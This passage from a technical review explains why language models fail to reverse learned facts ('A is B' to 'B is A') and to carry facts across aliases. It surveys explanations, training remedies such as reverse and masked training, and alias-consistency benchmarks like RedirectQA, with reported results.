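They first gave every entity its own embedding, so that the model never had to spell out a name. They scored it by mean reciprocal rank. For each question, the model ranks the possible answers by probability, and the score is 1 divided by the position of the right answer, so 1 if it comes first and 0.5 if it comes second. These scores are then averaged over all questions. Ordinary transformers averaged between 0.810 and 0.975 on reversed facts that were not in their training data, which means that the right answer came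 first on at least 62% of questions at the low end and at least 95% at the high end.

Wang and Sun then gave each entity a two-token name, as names would normally appear in a language model's input. Accuracy on reversed facts fell to 0.0%.

Wang and Sun connect this failure to the binding problem, an old question in neuroscience and cognitive science about how a brain or a network combines separate pieces of information into a representation of one thing. For example, someone who sees a red square and a blue circle has to keep the red with the square. A language model has to connect the places where an entity appears, so that what it learns in one place is available in another. Wang and Sun say transformers do this badly, for two reasons.

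One reason is that a model represents an entity differently as the subject of a sentence and as the answer it is about to produce. When the model reads "Uriah Hawthorne", it builds a representation from the tokens of the name. When it is about to produce the name, it has to use the earlier words in the sentence to build a representation that makes "Uriah" the most probable next token. Next-token prediction doesn't require the two representations to be the same.

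A made-up example with single numbers shows why it matters whether a model represents B the same way as subject and as answer. Suppose the model has learned from many other pairs that the forward relation adds 2 and the reverse relation subtracts 2. It can learn "A is B" by adjusting its numbers for A and B until they fit, for example with A at 3 and B at 5. It can then answer the reverse question without further training, since 5 − 2 = 3. But if B is 5 as the answer and 8 as the subject, the forward question still works, while the reverse question starts from 8 and gives 6, which is not A.

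Real representations are long vectors, and transformers don't necessarily add and subtract them like this. But the example shows how the model could learn a reverse fact without training on it, and why this depends on having one representation for both roles. The table W lacks this shared representation, because A as a subject is a row, A as an answer is a column, and the two have nothing in common.

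### How similar names interfere

The other reason is that training on one entity also changes the representations of others. A short calculation gives the size of this effect.

Suppose a network represents entity i by a vector v_i, which it computes as v_i = U h_i. Here h_i is the pattern of activity that the name produces in the layer before, and U is a matrix of weights that all entities share. Now train on a fact about a different entity, j. Let g_j be the gradient of the error with respect to v_j, so that moving v_j in the direction −g_j reduces the error. The network can't move v_j directly. It has to change U, and with step size η the change is −η g_j h_jᵀ. But v_i depends on U as well, so it moves too:

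Δv_i = −η (h_i · h_j) g_j

The dot product h_i · h_j measures how much the two patterns of activity overlap. Adding up the effects of training on every entity gives

Δv_i = −η |h_i|² g_i − η Σ_{j≠i} (h_i · h_j) g_j

The first part is the change that entity i needs. The second part is a mixture of changes meant for other entities, and it disappears only if their patterns don't overlap with entity i's.

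If the layer only marks which of the tokens "Anna", "Reed" and "Stone" are in a person's name, Anna Reed is (1, 1, 0) and Anna Stone is (1, 0, 1). Anna Reed's pattern has an overlap of 2 with itself and 1 with Anna Stone's. So whenever training moves Anna Reed's vector, Anna Stone's vector moves half as far in the same direction, even if the new fact has nothing to do with her. If each person had her own embedding, the two patterns could be (1, 0) and (0, 1), with zero overlap.

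This interference should harm reverse questions more than forward ones. If a change meant for Anna Reed spoils a forward fact about Anna Stone, training will probably repeat that fact and correct the error, but a reverse question that never appears in training gets no such correction.

### Testing the two causes

To stop a model from representing an entity differently as a subject and as an answer, Wang and Sun had it predict whole concepts instead of tokens, using a design based on the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). The model turns each name into a single vector. Given a subject and a relation, it predicts the answer's vector, and training compares this prediction with the vector the model gets by reading the answer's name. An entity must therefore have much the same representation in both roles.

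This model could reverse facts even though its entities' names were several tokens long. Wang and Sun did not use the usual ways of avoiding the reversal curse, which are adding reversed copies of the tested facts to the training data and letting the model see text to the right of the word it is predicting. The result therefore supports the first cause they proposed fairly directly.

They tested interference by varying how many entities shared the tokens in their names. More sharing made reversal worse, as the formula predicts. They then added memory layers, which hold a large table of vectors and use only a few for each input, and this improved reversal further. If different names select different entries, their activity patterns hardly overlap, so the unwanted part of the update shrinks.

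Wang and Sun also used reversal for a harder task, in which a model had to solve large arithmetic problems by combining many facts stored in its weights. Their model did better than leading language models of the time, even though those models had the facts in their prompts and could reason at length. They had built and trained it for this type of problem, so the comparison shows that reversing stored facts can be useful, but not that the design would make a better general-purpose model.

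Wang and Sun acknowledge that memory layers would hinder learning where there are synonyms. A memory layer helps by keeping different names apart. That is right for Anna Reed and Anna Stone, who are different people, but wrong for "NYT" and "The New York Times", where a fact learned under one name should ideally change the representation of the other. In the formula, the overlap between two names should be large when they mean the same thing and small when they don't, but spelling is a poor guide to whether they do.

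An experiment by Zhu and colleagues shows that overlap can help a model. They had found that networks couldn't infer A to C after learning A to B and B to C. The networks could do it when the three entities in each chain shared a token that no other chain had. The shared token helped because it marked the entities that belonged together, and "Anna" doesn't do that.

### Do the explanations conflict?

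Zhu and colleagues agree with Wang and Sun that training on "A is B" directly reinforces predicting B from A but not A from B, as *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) also states. Both explanations allow that a model could still learn the reverse indirectly. Zhu and colleagues study a model where this can't happen because the two directions share little or nothing, while Wang and Sun study when it can.

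Their experiments are harder to reconcile. Both groups gave each entity its own token and trained ordinary multi-layer transformers, but Zhu and colleagues' networks failed completely at reversal, while Wang and Sun's mostly succeeded.

The most likely reason is what else the training data contained about the tested entities. In Zhu and colleagues' data, a tested pair appears in just one training sentence. If that sentence is "A → B", then A is never an answer in training and B is never a subject. The reverse question therefore requires the network to produce a token that it has only learned not to produce, which may also be why the right answer sometimes became less probable than chance. In Wang and Sun's data, each tested entity appears in six relations, in random directions. If both directions are equally likely, the chance that an entity has the same role all six times is only about 3%.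 Nearly every entity is therefore a subject in some sentences and an answer in others, which gives the network a chance to connect the two roles.

But seeing entities in both roles doesn't seem to be enough. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) trained a model from scratch on facts about 1,000 entities and 20 relations. They stated nearly all of the facts in both directions, leaving out the reverse of only 200. Although the entities appeared as answers many times, a model trained by next-token prediction scored close to 0% on the missing reversals. Wang and Sun would predict this result if the names had several tokens. If each name was a single token, the result is evidence against their explanation, or at least shows that their success depends on some other detail of the training.

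Kim and colleagues (2026) give some further support to the idea that representation matters. In *Bilinear Representation Mitigates Reversal Curse and Enables Consistent Model Editing*, they report that training on a set of relational facts can lead a model to develop bilinear representations, and that these reduce the curse. In a bilinear representation, a relation is a matrix R, and the score for "a is related to b" is aᵀRb. The score for the reverse statement, bᵀRᵀa, is the same number, so a model that has learned from other pairs to use Rᵀ for the reverse relation gets every reversal automatically.

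Zhu and colleagues' model with overlapping embeddings is also bilinear, but it fails to infer "B is A" from "A is B". It differs in having fixed embeddings and only one matrix for everything. Because it has no separate representations of the forward and reverse relations, it can't encode the reverse as the transpose of the forward.

### From small networks to large ones

Billions of a large language model's weights take part in predictions about many different things, so training on "A is B" will change what the model predicts after B. The results of Berglund and colleagues and of Grosse and colleagues suggest that this change doesn't make A more likely. The small model of Zhu and colleagues therefore gives the right result for large models, but its explanation, that the two directions use separate weights, can't fully explain why large models behave this way.

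It does fit Lin and colleagues' multiple-choice results for name-first facts fairly well. In terms of the table, the model can look in the rows for the four names given as answer options, and one of those rows contains the forward entry.

How each name appeared in training may also explain part of the reversal curse. GPT-3 never had to produce Daphne Barrington's name from a description during training, which is close to the situation in Zhu and colleagues' experiments. But Grosse and colleagues found that word order also mattered for George Washington. This explanation can't account for that result, because his name must appear in every possible position in a large model's training data.

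The binding explanation fits that case better. The name "George Washington" has more than one token and shares tokens with many other names, and a model may well represent him differently when it is reading about him than when it is about to name him. But Wang and Sun's evidence comes from transformers trained on invented entities, whose facts all had the same simple form. To show that the same thing happens in a large model, someone would have to compare its representations of an entity in the two roles and check whether bringing them closer together lets the model reverse facts.

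## Do training changes that fix reversal give the model one shared fact?

Wang and Sun got a transformer to reverse facts by redesigning it. Most other remedies keep the usual design and change either the training text or what the model has to predict. Several of them lead to high scores on reversal tests, but a model could score well either by storing one fact that it can use in both directions or by learning "A is B" and "B is A" as separate facts. If it learns them separately, there is little reason to expect the remedy to help with aliases or other rewordings.

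### Training on reversed text

The most direct remedy is to train the model on each text backwards as well as forwards. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) tests several ways of doing this. The simplest reverses the word order, so "Tom Cruise was born to Mary Lee Pfeiffer" becomes "Pfeiffer Lee Mary to born was Cruise Tom". The model still reads from left to right, so it has to predict Cruise after reading about Pfeiffer, but it also learns the names backwards.

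Another version therefore uses a program to find names and keeps each one whole, as in "Mary Lee Pfeiffer to born was Tom Cruise". A third version, which doesn't need to find names, cuts the text into chunks of random length and reverses the order of the chunks, but not the words inside them.

Golovneva and colleagues compared these on made-up names. The training data had every pair in the forward direction and half of them in reverse, and the test was on the other half. These are the percentages of reverse questions that the models got right:

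| Extra training text | Two-word names | Three-word names | Five-word names |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Words reversed | 95.8 | 16.9 | 2.0 |
| Names kept whole | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Random chunks, up to two words | 100 | 98.4 | 22.7 |
| Random chunks, up to five words | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Reverse training also worked on Berglund and colleagues' invented celebrities. Without it, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on name-first sentences never produced the right name from a description. Reverse training raised accuracy to 89.7% when names were kept whole and 99.0% when the text was reversed in random chunks. Producing descriptions from names after description-first training was harder. Accuracy reached 70.0% with random chunks but only 6.0% with names kept whole, because the descriptions were still scrambled.

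The method helped less when used in pretraining. A model with 1.4 billion parameters could name a real celebrity when given the celebrity's parent in 3.6% of cases, compared with 0.9% for a model trained ordinarily with the same amount of computation. The random-chunk version scored slightly lower on standard benchmarks of general ability, averaging 48.8% compared with 49.4% for the ordinary model, which had seen twice as much original text.

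Tests on the biographies from Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments show that the new ability can be narrow. A model trained on reversed text with names kept whole gave a person's full name 99.0% of the time from all six facts about them, but 0.0% of the time from the birth date alone. Shared birth dates, which are probably common among 100,000 people, would not reduce the score to zero. Golovneva and colleagues explain that the name comes after all the other facts in the reversed text, so the model learns to produce it from all of them together.

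The same model gave only 0.3% of surnames correctly when the question asked for the surname alone. In its training text a surname always followed a first name, and it apparently couldn't produce the surname without writing the first name first. A model trained on fully reversed words showed the opposite pattern, getting 99.3% of surnames and 0.0% of full names right. Each model had learned to predict names in the order they appeared in its reversed text.

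### Predicting hidden words

Masked training hides some words and has the model predict them from the words on both sides. If the name is hidden in "Daphne Barrington directed 'A Journey Through Time'", the model has to predict the director from the film, as it would for a reverse question. In the one-layer model, this means predicting A from B, so training raises W_BA, the entry in table W that next-token prediction doesn't change.

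Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse*, tested the effect of the training objective using GLM, a family of models that can be trained with either next-token prediction or blank-filling. They trained the same models on the same facts, each written with the name before the description. After training with blank-filling, the 2-billion-parameter model produced the name from its description 88% of the time and the 10-billion-parameter model 74%, while the models trained with next-token prediction never did. This is good evidence that the training objective matters, since nothing else differed.

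The share of text hidden during training also matters. BERT-style training usually hides about 15% of the tokens. In *The Factorization Curse*, Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024) point out that this rarely hides all of a long name, so the model can fill the gap from the part left visible. On made-up pairs, a model trained with a fixed rate scored 22% on reverse questions and 21% on forward ones. When the share of hidden tokens varied at random between none and all, the model scored 100% on both.

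Models trained with varied masking also produced full names from birth dates alone 68% of the time. Reverse training had failed at this, although its test used 100,000 people rather than 10,000. The benefit was much smaller on real Wikipedia text, where varied masking raised a small model's score on reverse questions from 4.3% with next-token prediction to 7.9% and slightly lowered its score on forward questions.

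Training on reversed text can lead a model to reverse relations that hold in only one direction. "Alice likes Bob" doesn't mean that Bob likes Alice. Kitouni and colleagues tested for this with chains in which A leads to B and B leads to C, asking what comes before or after B. A model trained on unmarked reversed text answered from the wrong side of B 44% of the time. Marking the reversed text removed these errors, and the model trained with varied masking didn't make them either.

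### Diffusion models and masked fine-tuning

Diffusion language models use varied masking on a large scale. They start with blanks and fill them in over several steps to generate text. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* examines why this masking should help with reversal even though the blank comes first in the training example "[blank] is B" and last in the question "B is [blank]".

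In the paper's one-layer model, B adds α × Y_AB to the score for A, where Y_AB is how strongly B predicts A and α is the attention weight from the blank to B. Training on the first sentence raises Y_AB, and the model uses the same Y_AB for the second sentence, so only α changes with the order.

The experiments match the theory fairly well. Small models scored 99.8% in the reverse direction when their position encoding kept the two attention scores perfectly correlated. They scored 43.1% with the encoding most current models use, and 11.5% with an older one that mixes position into the stored content.

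The paper also reports results for large models fine-tuned on real-world facts stated in one direction. Two diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream, answered 81.5% and 35.0% of the reverse questions correctly, while three autoregressive models answered between 0% and 2.8% correctly. One of the three, Qwen-3.5, is a reasoning model, but a 32-token limit left it little room to reason.

In this theory, one number represents the strength of B as evidence for A, whatever the word order. A separate number, Y_BA, represents the strength of A as evidence for B. Masked training can raise both from a single sentence, which is an advantage, but the model still stores the two directions separately.

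An ordinary autoregressive model can learn in a similar way. In *Diffusion-Inspired Masked Fine-Tuning for Knowledge Injection in Autoregressive LLMs*, Pan, Hahami and colleagues (2025) put a text with some tokens hidden into the prompt and trained the model to write out the original. The model still predicts one token at a time, and at test time it gets ordinary questions with no hidden tokens. The table gives scores on reverse questions, calculated as the percentage of words in the right answer that appear in the response. Each model was trained on only one wording of each text.

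| Model and training | Name-first celebrities | Biographies | New Wikipedia articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, ordinary fine-tuning | 0.0 | 0.2 | 28.2 |
| Llama 8B, reverse training | 12.5 | 1.1 | 42.5 |
| Llama 8B, masked fine-tuning | 94.9 | 59.8 | 93.0 |
| LLaDA 8B, diffusion | 91.3 | 69.6 | 77.8 |

Reverse training did far worse here than in Golovneva and colleagues' experiments. The lack of paraphrases may partly explain this, since the model also learned the forward facts poorly.

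Pan and colleagues checked that masked fine-tuning does more than add variety to the prompts. When they replaced the masked text with random tokens, scores fell to the level of ordinary fine-tuning. Training with no text masked also failed, because the model could copy the text. Masked fine-tuning roughly doubles the computation for each training step, though the model needs fewer steps.

### The Identity Bridge

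Masked and reverse training include examples in which the model must predict A from B. To avoid such examples, Ma and colleagues add sentences that only relate a name to itself, such as "The name of Alice is Alice", and call them the Identity Bridge. These sentences contain no information about who is married to whom, but they can change the model's final weights.

In their one-layer model, a question is an entity s and a relation r, with vectors z_s and z_r. The model's scores for the possible answers are

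½ M (z_s + z_r),

where M is the product of the value and output matrices. Let a be Alice, b her husband Bob, r₊ "husband" and r₋ "wife". Training on the forward fact teaches the model to answer b to [a, r₊]. The reverse question is [b, r₋], and h(s′) is the score it gives the right answer, a, minus the score it gives a wrong answer s′. The two theorems are:

- With forward facts only, h(a′) = 0 for every other wife a′. The model has no reason to prefer Alice.
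- With the identity sentences added, h(s′) > 0 for every wrong answer s′. Alice gets the highest score.

Both theorems describe the weights that gradient descent approaches in the long run and assume that the optimisation problem has a single solution. They rely on the bias toward a small nuclear norm that Huang and colleagues described.

A simplified example shows why this preference helps. Take one couple, leave the relation out, and set every score that training calls for to 1. The forward fact and the two identity sentences fill three entries, and x is the untrained one:

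| Score for | After reading "Alice" | After reading "Bob" |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1 | x |
| Bob | 1 | 1 |

The nuclear norm of this table is √(3 + x² + 2|1 − x|). It is about 2.24 when x = 0 and reaches its minimum of 2 when x = 1, so the solution with the smallest norm includes the link from Bob to Alice. Without the identity sentences, the two entries that link a name to itself are 0. The norm is then 1 + |x|, which is smallest when x = 0, so the solution has no reverse link.

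In this table "Bob" points equally to Alice and to Bob himself. The model can choose Alice because of another assumption, that the vector for "wife" is the exact opposite of the vector for "husband" (z_r₋ = −z_r₊). Training teaches the model to favour husbands' names when the relation is "husband", so it automatically favours wives' names when the relation is "wife". Ma and colleagues defend this assumption by citing word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". It's a reasonable idealisation of what pretraining might provide, but it gives the model the inverse rule in advance, so the theorem covers applying that rule to new facts, not learning it.

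Ma and colleagues then fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on 100 invented couples. It answered about 50% of the reverse questions correctly, compared with almost none when trained on forward facts alone, and the result was similar for parents and children. Sentences like "The name of Alice is Alice" did not work on this model. It needed three kinds of sentence: "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice", "The name of Alice's husband is Bob" (repeated six times) and "The name of Bob is Bob". The first is much closer to the reverse question than "The name of Alice is Alice" is, because it trains the model to produce "Alice" after "the wife of", though it does not contain "Bob".

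The model also learned a shortcut from the same sentence. It copied the name that follows "the wife of", so it output that Bob's wife is Bob. It learned this within a few training steps, well before any reversals. The error became rarer and then slowly more common again, and Ma and colleagues say it is hard to eliminate and keeps the method's accuracy well below 100%. Accuracy also fell with longer names, from nearly 100% when they were single-token numbers to about 10% when they had three tokens, which fits Wang and Sun's finding that reversal is harder with longer names.

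### One entry or two?

Coda-Forno and colleagues looked inside models that had learned to reverse facts. They used BERT-style masked training and Pan and colleagues' masked fine-tuning. As in their next-token prediction experiment, the models saw many facts in both directions and were tested on others they had seen only in the forward direction. The researchers call A the source and B the target.

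| Test data | Masked training | Masked fine-tuning | Either method, source never hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple three-token facts | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Comparisons of nonsense words | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Invented celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

For the nonsense words and celebrities, the masked training used BERT-large, with 340 million parameters, while the masked fine-tuning used Gemma-3, with 4 billion. The first two columns of scores therefore don't compare the methods fairly.

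In the last column, the researchers still hid the relation and the target, but never the source, so the model never had to work out A from B. With masked fine-tuning, the model still wrote A in its output, but it could copy A from the prompt. Reversal failed completely in every case, so seeing A and B together, with attention in both directions, was not enough to produce reversal.

In a further test, Coda-Forno and colleagues applied the same idea to the forward direction by hiding the source (A) and the relation during training, but never the target (B). The model saw B in every training example and used it to predict A. It still scored 0% when it had to fill in B after A, the same order as in training, because it had learned to produce only the words it had been trained to predict.

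The models had learned more than that A and B go together. After reading that femp are more dangerous than glon, they did not answer "femp" when asked what glon are more dangerous than. They also had to generalise somewhat rather than repeat memorised strings, because they had practised filling in the first word of "A > B" but were tested on continuing "B <". However, they still needed practice at getting from B to A for each fact.

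Coda-Forno and colleagues tested whether the two directions were linked inside the model by recording its internal activity just before it answered. They compared the recordings using cosine distance, which is 0 when two vectors point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. If the model had one representation of the fact, the activity for "A > …" and "B < …" should be close, but it was not. In the BERT-style model, a fact was about as far from its own reverse as from an unrelated fact.

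Even if a model represents a fact and its reverse far apart, the same step might always lead from one to the other. To test this, Coda-Forno and colleagues subtracted the activity for each reverse fact from the activity for the forward one. They then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to distinguish these differences from the differences between two separate facts. After masked fine-tuning, the probe did no better than chance when the other fact was unrelated or shared only the relation. In the BERT-style model, it failed mainly when the two facts shared a source. They conclude that both models probably store the two directions as separate entries.

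That is plausible, but the tests are indirect. A linear probe can't rule out a nonlinear link, as the paper acknowledges. The distance test is also weak because the model is about to say B in one case and A in the other, so the distance may reflect the different outputs even if the model uses one shared fact. In the earlier example with single numbers, the two answers were 5 and 3 even though the model used one shared set of values.

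Kitouni and colleagues also saw signs of a more regular structure in a model trained with varied masking. When they plotted its two main directions of variation, the entities formed a pattern that seemed to extend to pairs the model had never seen in reverse. But this was only a plot of one small model. The model's failure when training never hides the source is stronger evidence than the plot or the probe, because it shows what the model can no longer do when the training is changed.

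### What a remedy has to show

If a developer only wants a model to reverse a known list of facts, two entries are enough. To claim that the model has one shared fact, a remedy should also work for equivalent questions that it did not train. He, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *DiffER*, provide a useful test of this. They trained LLaDA on statements of the form "A's parent is B" and a matching question, then asked about the same facts in four ways:

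| Question | Right answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Who is A's parent? | B | 92.0% |
| Whose child is A? | B | 24.5% |
| Whose parent is B? | A | 24.9% |
| Who is B's child? | A | 46.7% |

The score of 46.7% on "Who is B's child?" is weak evidence of progress on the reversal curse, because the model did worse on "Whose child is A?", which goes in the trained direction and has the same answer as the training question. When He and colleagues trained on that wording instead, accuracy on "Who is B's child?" dropped to 0.3%. This may be partly overfitting, since they trained on one question format for 50 rounds. Still, a model with one usable fact about A and B should not depend this much on the wording. The researchers' own remedy, which hides whole names and adds some reversed facts and practice with inverse relations, raised the 46.7% to only 49.8%.

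These experiments did not test aliases, which would be harder. In the table W, masked training on "Jack Back is David Guetta" and "David Guetta is a DJ" would add the reverse of each link, but no link between Jack Back and DJ, because no sentence contains both. The model could therefore pass every reversal test on these two sentences and still fail to answer that Jack Back is a DJ.

A convincing experiment would therefore teach the model a fact under one name, teach it the alias in a separate text, and then ask about the fact using the alias. It would also include pairs that are not equivalent, such as "Alice likes Bob" and "Bob likes Alice", to catch a model that has only learned to swap names.

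## How often do answers change when only the name changes?

Trained language models have already read about many people and things under several names, so researchers can test them on aliases without teaching them anything first. In an early test of equivalence, Hupkes and colleagues gave functions in an artificial language second names and checked whether small networks treated both names alike. Another early test, by Elazar and colleagues, reworded questions about real facts but kept the names. In their dataset RedirectQA, Nishida and colleagues keep the wording and change the name.

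### One fact under several names

The names come from Wikipedia redirects, which take readers from one title to another, such as from "Edson Arantes do Nascimento" to "Pelé". Editors label many redirects by type, such as "from birth names" or "from initialisms", so Nishida and colleagues could choose 33 types in which both titles normally refer to the same thing.

RedirectQA contains questions that differ only in the name they use for the same subject. For example, "What is Pelé's occupation?" and "What is Edson Arantes do Nascimento's occupation?" both have the answer "footballer". The dataset covers 14,672 facts and has 15,888 pairs of a canonical name and another name. The other names include 8,667 alternative names and abbreviations, 4,928 spelling variants and 2,884 common errors, such as misspellings. Some names belong to more than one group.

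Nishida and colleagues tested 13 models:

- Pythia with 410 million, 2.8 billion, 6.9 billion and 12 billion parameters
- OpenSciRef with 0.4 billion and 1.7 billion
- OLMo 2 with 1 billion, 7 billion, 13 billion and 32 billion
- Qwen 3 30B, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o-mini

None of these models is close to the most capable ones of late 2026. GPT-4o-mini, the only proprietary model, was already small when OpenAI released it in July 2024. The other twelve could write at most 15 tokens per answer, too few to work out whose alias they were reading before they answered.

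### Which changes of name matter?

Every kind of model in the test got some questions right under one name and wrong under another. Spelling variants, such as a missing accent or a different capital letter, changed answers least often. Alternative names and abbreviations changed them considerably more often, and common errors generally fell in between. Initialisms such as "NYT" were especially hard. Long forms of a name were easier, perhaps because they give the model more words to use. Larger models tended to be more consistent than smaller ones from the same family. A second wording of the questions gave much the same pattern.

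An earlier version of the dataset shows how large these differences can be. Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2025), in *Wikipediaリダイレクト情報を活用したエンティティベース質問応答データセットの構築*, tested only Pythia-12B. Their counts give these percentages:

| Type of other name | Pairs | Right under canonical name | Right under other name | Retention | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aliases and abbreviations | 4,731 | 23.6 | 20.7 | 68.6 | 88.0 |
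| Spelling variants | 7,104 | 42.6 | 39.2 | 84.2 | 90.0 |
| Common errors | 705 | 25.7 | 21.3 | 71.3 | 89.6 |

When the model answered a question correctly under the canonical name, it got the same question wrong 31% of the time with an alias or abbreviation and 16% of the time with a spelling variant. Consistency and accuracy barely show this difference. With aliases and abbreviations, the outcome changed in 566 pairs, but accuracy fell by only about three points because the model lost 351 right answers and gained 215 others. Comparing only the two accuracies would hide most of these changes. The figure for common errors is less certain because it rests on only 181 questions that the model got right under the canonical name.

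A single letter can be enough. Pythia-12B correctly gave Carl Pavano's sport as baseball, but answered ice hockey for "Karl Pavano".

In the 215 gains, the model answered correctly only under the alias. For example, it gave George Clanton's occupation as boxer but correctly answered singer for Mirror Kisses, another name the musician has used. Nishida and colleagues think "George Clanton" is probably the better-known name, so a model may not recall the most from the name people know best. But "Mirror Kisses" also sounds like a musical act, so the model may have guessed correctly. Lucky guesses under the canonical name also inflate the 31%.

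Some of the lost answers may also be due to the names themselves. RedirectQA includes 977 bare surnames and 395 bare given names. Even a surname that matches nothing else in Wikidata gives a model, or a person, less information than a full name does.

### Newer models

Some 2026 tests give newer models altered names, though none repeats RedirectQA. *When the Text Is Silent* (2026) tested models on slightly altered names of public figures. Gemini 3.8 Flash took the altered name for the real person in 95.3% of cases, GPT-5.6 Luna in 79.2% and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 66.0%. Newer models therefore seem to cope with small spelling changes too. This can lead to mistakes, because a similar name can belong to somebody else. Gemini and GPT also treated 14% to 20% of made-up names as those of specific, known people. Tolerating spelling changes doesn't help a model link Jack Back to David Guetta, because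 the two names look nothing alike.

*Honeyed Words, Hidden Daggers* (2026) tests whether models notice mock politeness in stories, and one version of the test replaces the characters' names throughout. The dialogue and plot stayed in the prompt, so the models still had the information they needed. But with thinking switched off, four models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.8-Max, lost between 3.5 and 9.7 percentage points on average. The most likely reason is that the original names had helped them remember the stories. The result shows that names still affect recent models' answers, but because the new names were invented, it doesn't measure how often models fail on real aliases.

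### Does a model learn each name separately?

If a model stored facts separately for each name, its accuracy on questions about "Jack Back" would depend on how often it had read that name, and texts about "David Guetta", the same person, would not help. If it pooled everything it read about a person, only the total number of mentions under both names would matter.

Nishida and colleagues compared these possibilities by counting names in training text. They used the Pile (the roughly 300 billion tokens on which Pythia and OpenSciRef were trained) and a tenth of the documents from the first stage of OLMo 2's training. A program linked passages to Wikipedia articles, which gave two counts for each name. Entity frequency counts all mentions of the person or thing, and surface frequency counts only the mentions that use that exact name.

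The two frequencies tend to rise together, so a simple correlation with accuracy can't separate them. A partial correlation can. It takes two quantities, X and Y, subtracts from each what a straight-line fit on a third quantity Z would predict, and correlates what is left:

r(X, Y | Z) = [r(X, Y) − r(X, Z) r(Y, Z)] / √{[1 − r(X, Z)²] [1 − r(Y, Z)²]}

When Pythia-12B is given a name other than the canonical one, its accuracy correlates at 0.196 with log entity frequency and at 0.146 with log surface frequency. The published results imply that the two log frequencies correlate with each other at about 0.46. With surface frequency held constant, the partial correlation between entity frequency and accuracy is therefore about 0.15. So among equally common names, the model does somewhat better on those of more frequently mentioned people or things.

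| Model and names | Entity frequency, with surface frequency held fixed | Surface frequency, with entity frequency held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12B, canonical | 0.148 | −0.009 |
| Pythia-12B, other | 0.146 | 0.064 |
| OLMo 2 32B, canonical | 0.113 | −0.032 |
| OLMo 2 32B, other | 0.065 | 0.114 |

Questions that use a canonical name seem to benefit from texts that use other names, while questions that use an alias also depend on how often the model has seen that alias. If models stored facts separately for each name, the first column would be close to zero, and it isn't. The second column is close to zero only for canonical names, but it would be close to zero for every name if models pooled facts across names.

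The effects are small. A partial correlation of 0.146 explains only about 2% of the variation in accuracy that surface frequency leaves unexplained. The analysis also had to exclude names that the program never found in the text, which reduced the Pile data from 30,560 name-fact combinations to 4,284. This must have removed many of the rarest aliases, where failures are probably most common.

Counting errors could also make separate storage look like a shared record. If the program miscounts how often a name appears, holding that count fixed doesn't fully remove the effect of the name's true frequency, and some of that effect will look like an effect of entity frequency. Answers about better-known people may also be easier to guess. The results are evidence against the simplest version of separate storage, but not strong evidence for a shared record.

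In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) annotated English Wikipedia with who or what each passage mentions, then trained 12 models with up to 1 billion parameters on it. The annotations include indirect mentions, such as "the team" for the Buffalo Bills, which a search for names would miss. Adding aliases to the search makes it less precise, because "Buffalo" can also mean a city or an animal.

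For each fact, the researchers found the training steps in which the subject and the answer appeared in the same text, then calculated the share of those steps that named both explicitly rather than using a pronoun or a phrase like "the 47th president". For facts that appeared more than ten times, this share was slightly higher when the 1-billion-parameter model answered correctly than when it didn't. The gap was wider for facts that appeared more than a thousand times. The rarest facts couldn't be compared this way because all of their training steps contained explicit mentions.

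One would expect this if a fact stated about "he" in the training text only partly carries over to the man's name. Training also splits long articles into separate pieces, so a later piece of the article on the quarterback Josh Allen may call him only "Allen". But the result is a correlation, and texts that repeat full names may also state facts more clearly. Gottesman and colleagues suggest replacing indirect mentions with names and retraining, which would be a much better test.

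There is also some evidence that different names for the same thing can share a neuron inside a model. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) searched for individual neurons that respond to a particular person or thing, and found the same neuron for most spellings and phrasings of "Barack Obama". It also found one neuron for variants of "FBI" and another for "Paris" in several languages. However, these names are among the most frequently mentioned in any training set, and the results were much less consistent in other families of models.

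### Does the model know that the names match?

Sometimes a model fails on an alias because it hasn't learned what the alias refers to. *FishNet++* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5-VL translated correctly between the common and scientific names of 35,133 marine species only 3.6% of the time in each direction, compared with 40.0% for a set of birds. For most of the fish, the model therefore could not have used the scientific name to retrieve a fact learned under the common name.

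Pythia-12B's near-chance score of 52% on the yes-or-no test is harder to interpret. Its results for different types of name don't match its results on factual questions. It accepted 39% of the true pairs involving aliases and abbreviations but only 31% of those involving spelling variants, even though spelling variants did much less harm when it answered questions. It accepted initialisms and long names at similar rates (50% and 46%), but long names gave more consistent answers.

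So a model's ability to confirm an equivalence when asked doesn't explain which names get correct answers. For spelling variants, this may be because the names share most of their text. A model may recall the same facts from "Beesleys Point Bridge" and "Beesley's Point Bridge" without ever identifying them as two names for one bridge. The test also made spelling variants hard to confirm, because many of its false pairs differed by a single letter.

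Pythia-12B may know more equivalences than its score of 52% indicates, because a tendency to answer yes or no can hide what a model knows. Gopal, Pravin and colleagues (2026), in *Same Entity, Different Script*, asked five models whether two names belonged to the same person, using 601 pairs of a canonical name and an alias. Each pair was written both in Latin letters and in Devanagari, the script of Hindi and Marathi. With the question in Marathi and both names in Devanagari, Qwen2.5-7B accepted 8.5% of the true pairs and rejected 99.8% of the false ones. Gemma-2-2b accepted 91.8% of the true pairs but rejected only 25.2% of the false ones. Because Qwen answered no to nearly every pair and Gemma answered yes to most, these results reveal little about which names either model could match.

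Gopal and colleagues then compared Qwen's internal scores for "yes" and "no". Adding the same constant to the difference between the two scores for every pair raised the model's average accuracy on true and false pairs from 52.5% to 87.9%. Before this adjustment, Qwen's accuracy was almost exactly the same as Pythia-12B's. A model can therefore have a good deal of information about which names match and still score close to chance because it answers "no" too often.

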